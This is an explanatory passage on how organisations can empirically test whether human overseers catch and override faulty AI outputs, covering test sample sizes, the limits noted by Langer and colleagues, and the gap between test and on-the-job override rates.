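The alternative is to observe overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and correctly override bad decisions. Researchers could also compare designs, for example by giving only some overseers a particular kind of explanation. Forecasting suits such tests because the outcomes of past cases are known. An organisation could show its experts archived forecasts they do not remember, ask which ones they would override, and calculate both rates from the override example.

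Such a test has to be fairly large. If an expert caught 30 of 50 serious errors, the 95% confidence interval for her long-run rate would be about 46% to 72%. With 95 wrong overrides, the break-even ratio could range from about 2.6 to 4.1. She would have to review 1,000 forecasts to see 50 serious errors at their natural frequency. The organisation could shorten the test by including a higher share of bad forecasts, but she might then be more alert than she is at work, where errors are rare.

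Langer and colleagues acknowledge that empirical tests are expensive, need specialist knowledge and may not carry over from one setting to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, though an update to the model is a good reason to do so. Some risks are hard to test for. For example, people disagree about what counts as a fair hiring decision, so there is no agreed list of errors for the overseer to find. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result.

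A test can also overestimate how well overseers perform at work, because it leaves out the pressures of the job. The Polish advisers might have spotted many wrong classifications in a test with no queue of job seekers and no manager who disliked overrides. An organisation should therefore compare the test results with its records of actual overrides. If its experts catch 60% of serious errors in the test but only 20% at work, more information about the model's errors is unlikely to eliminate the difference. The organisation should look first at the experts' workload and their freedom to disagree with the model.
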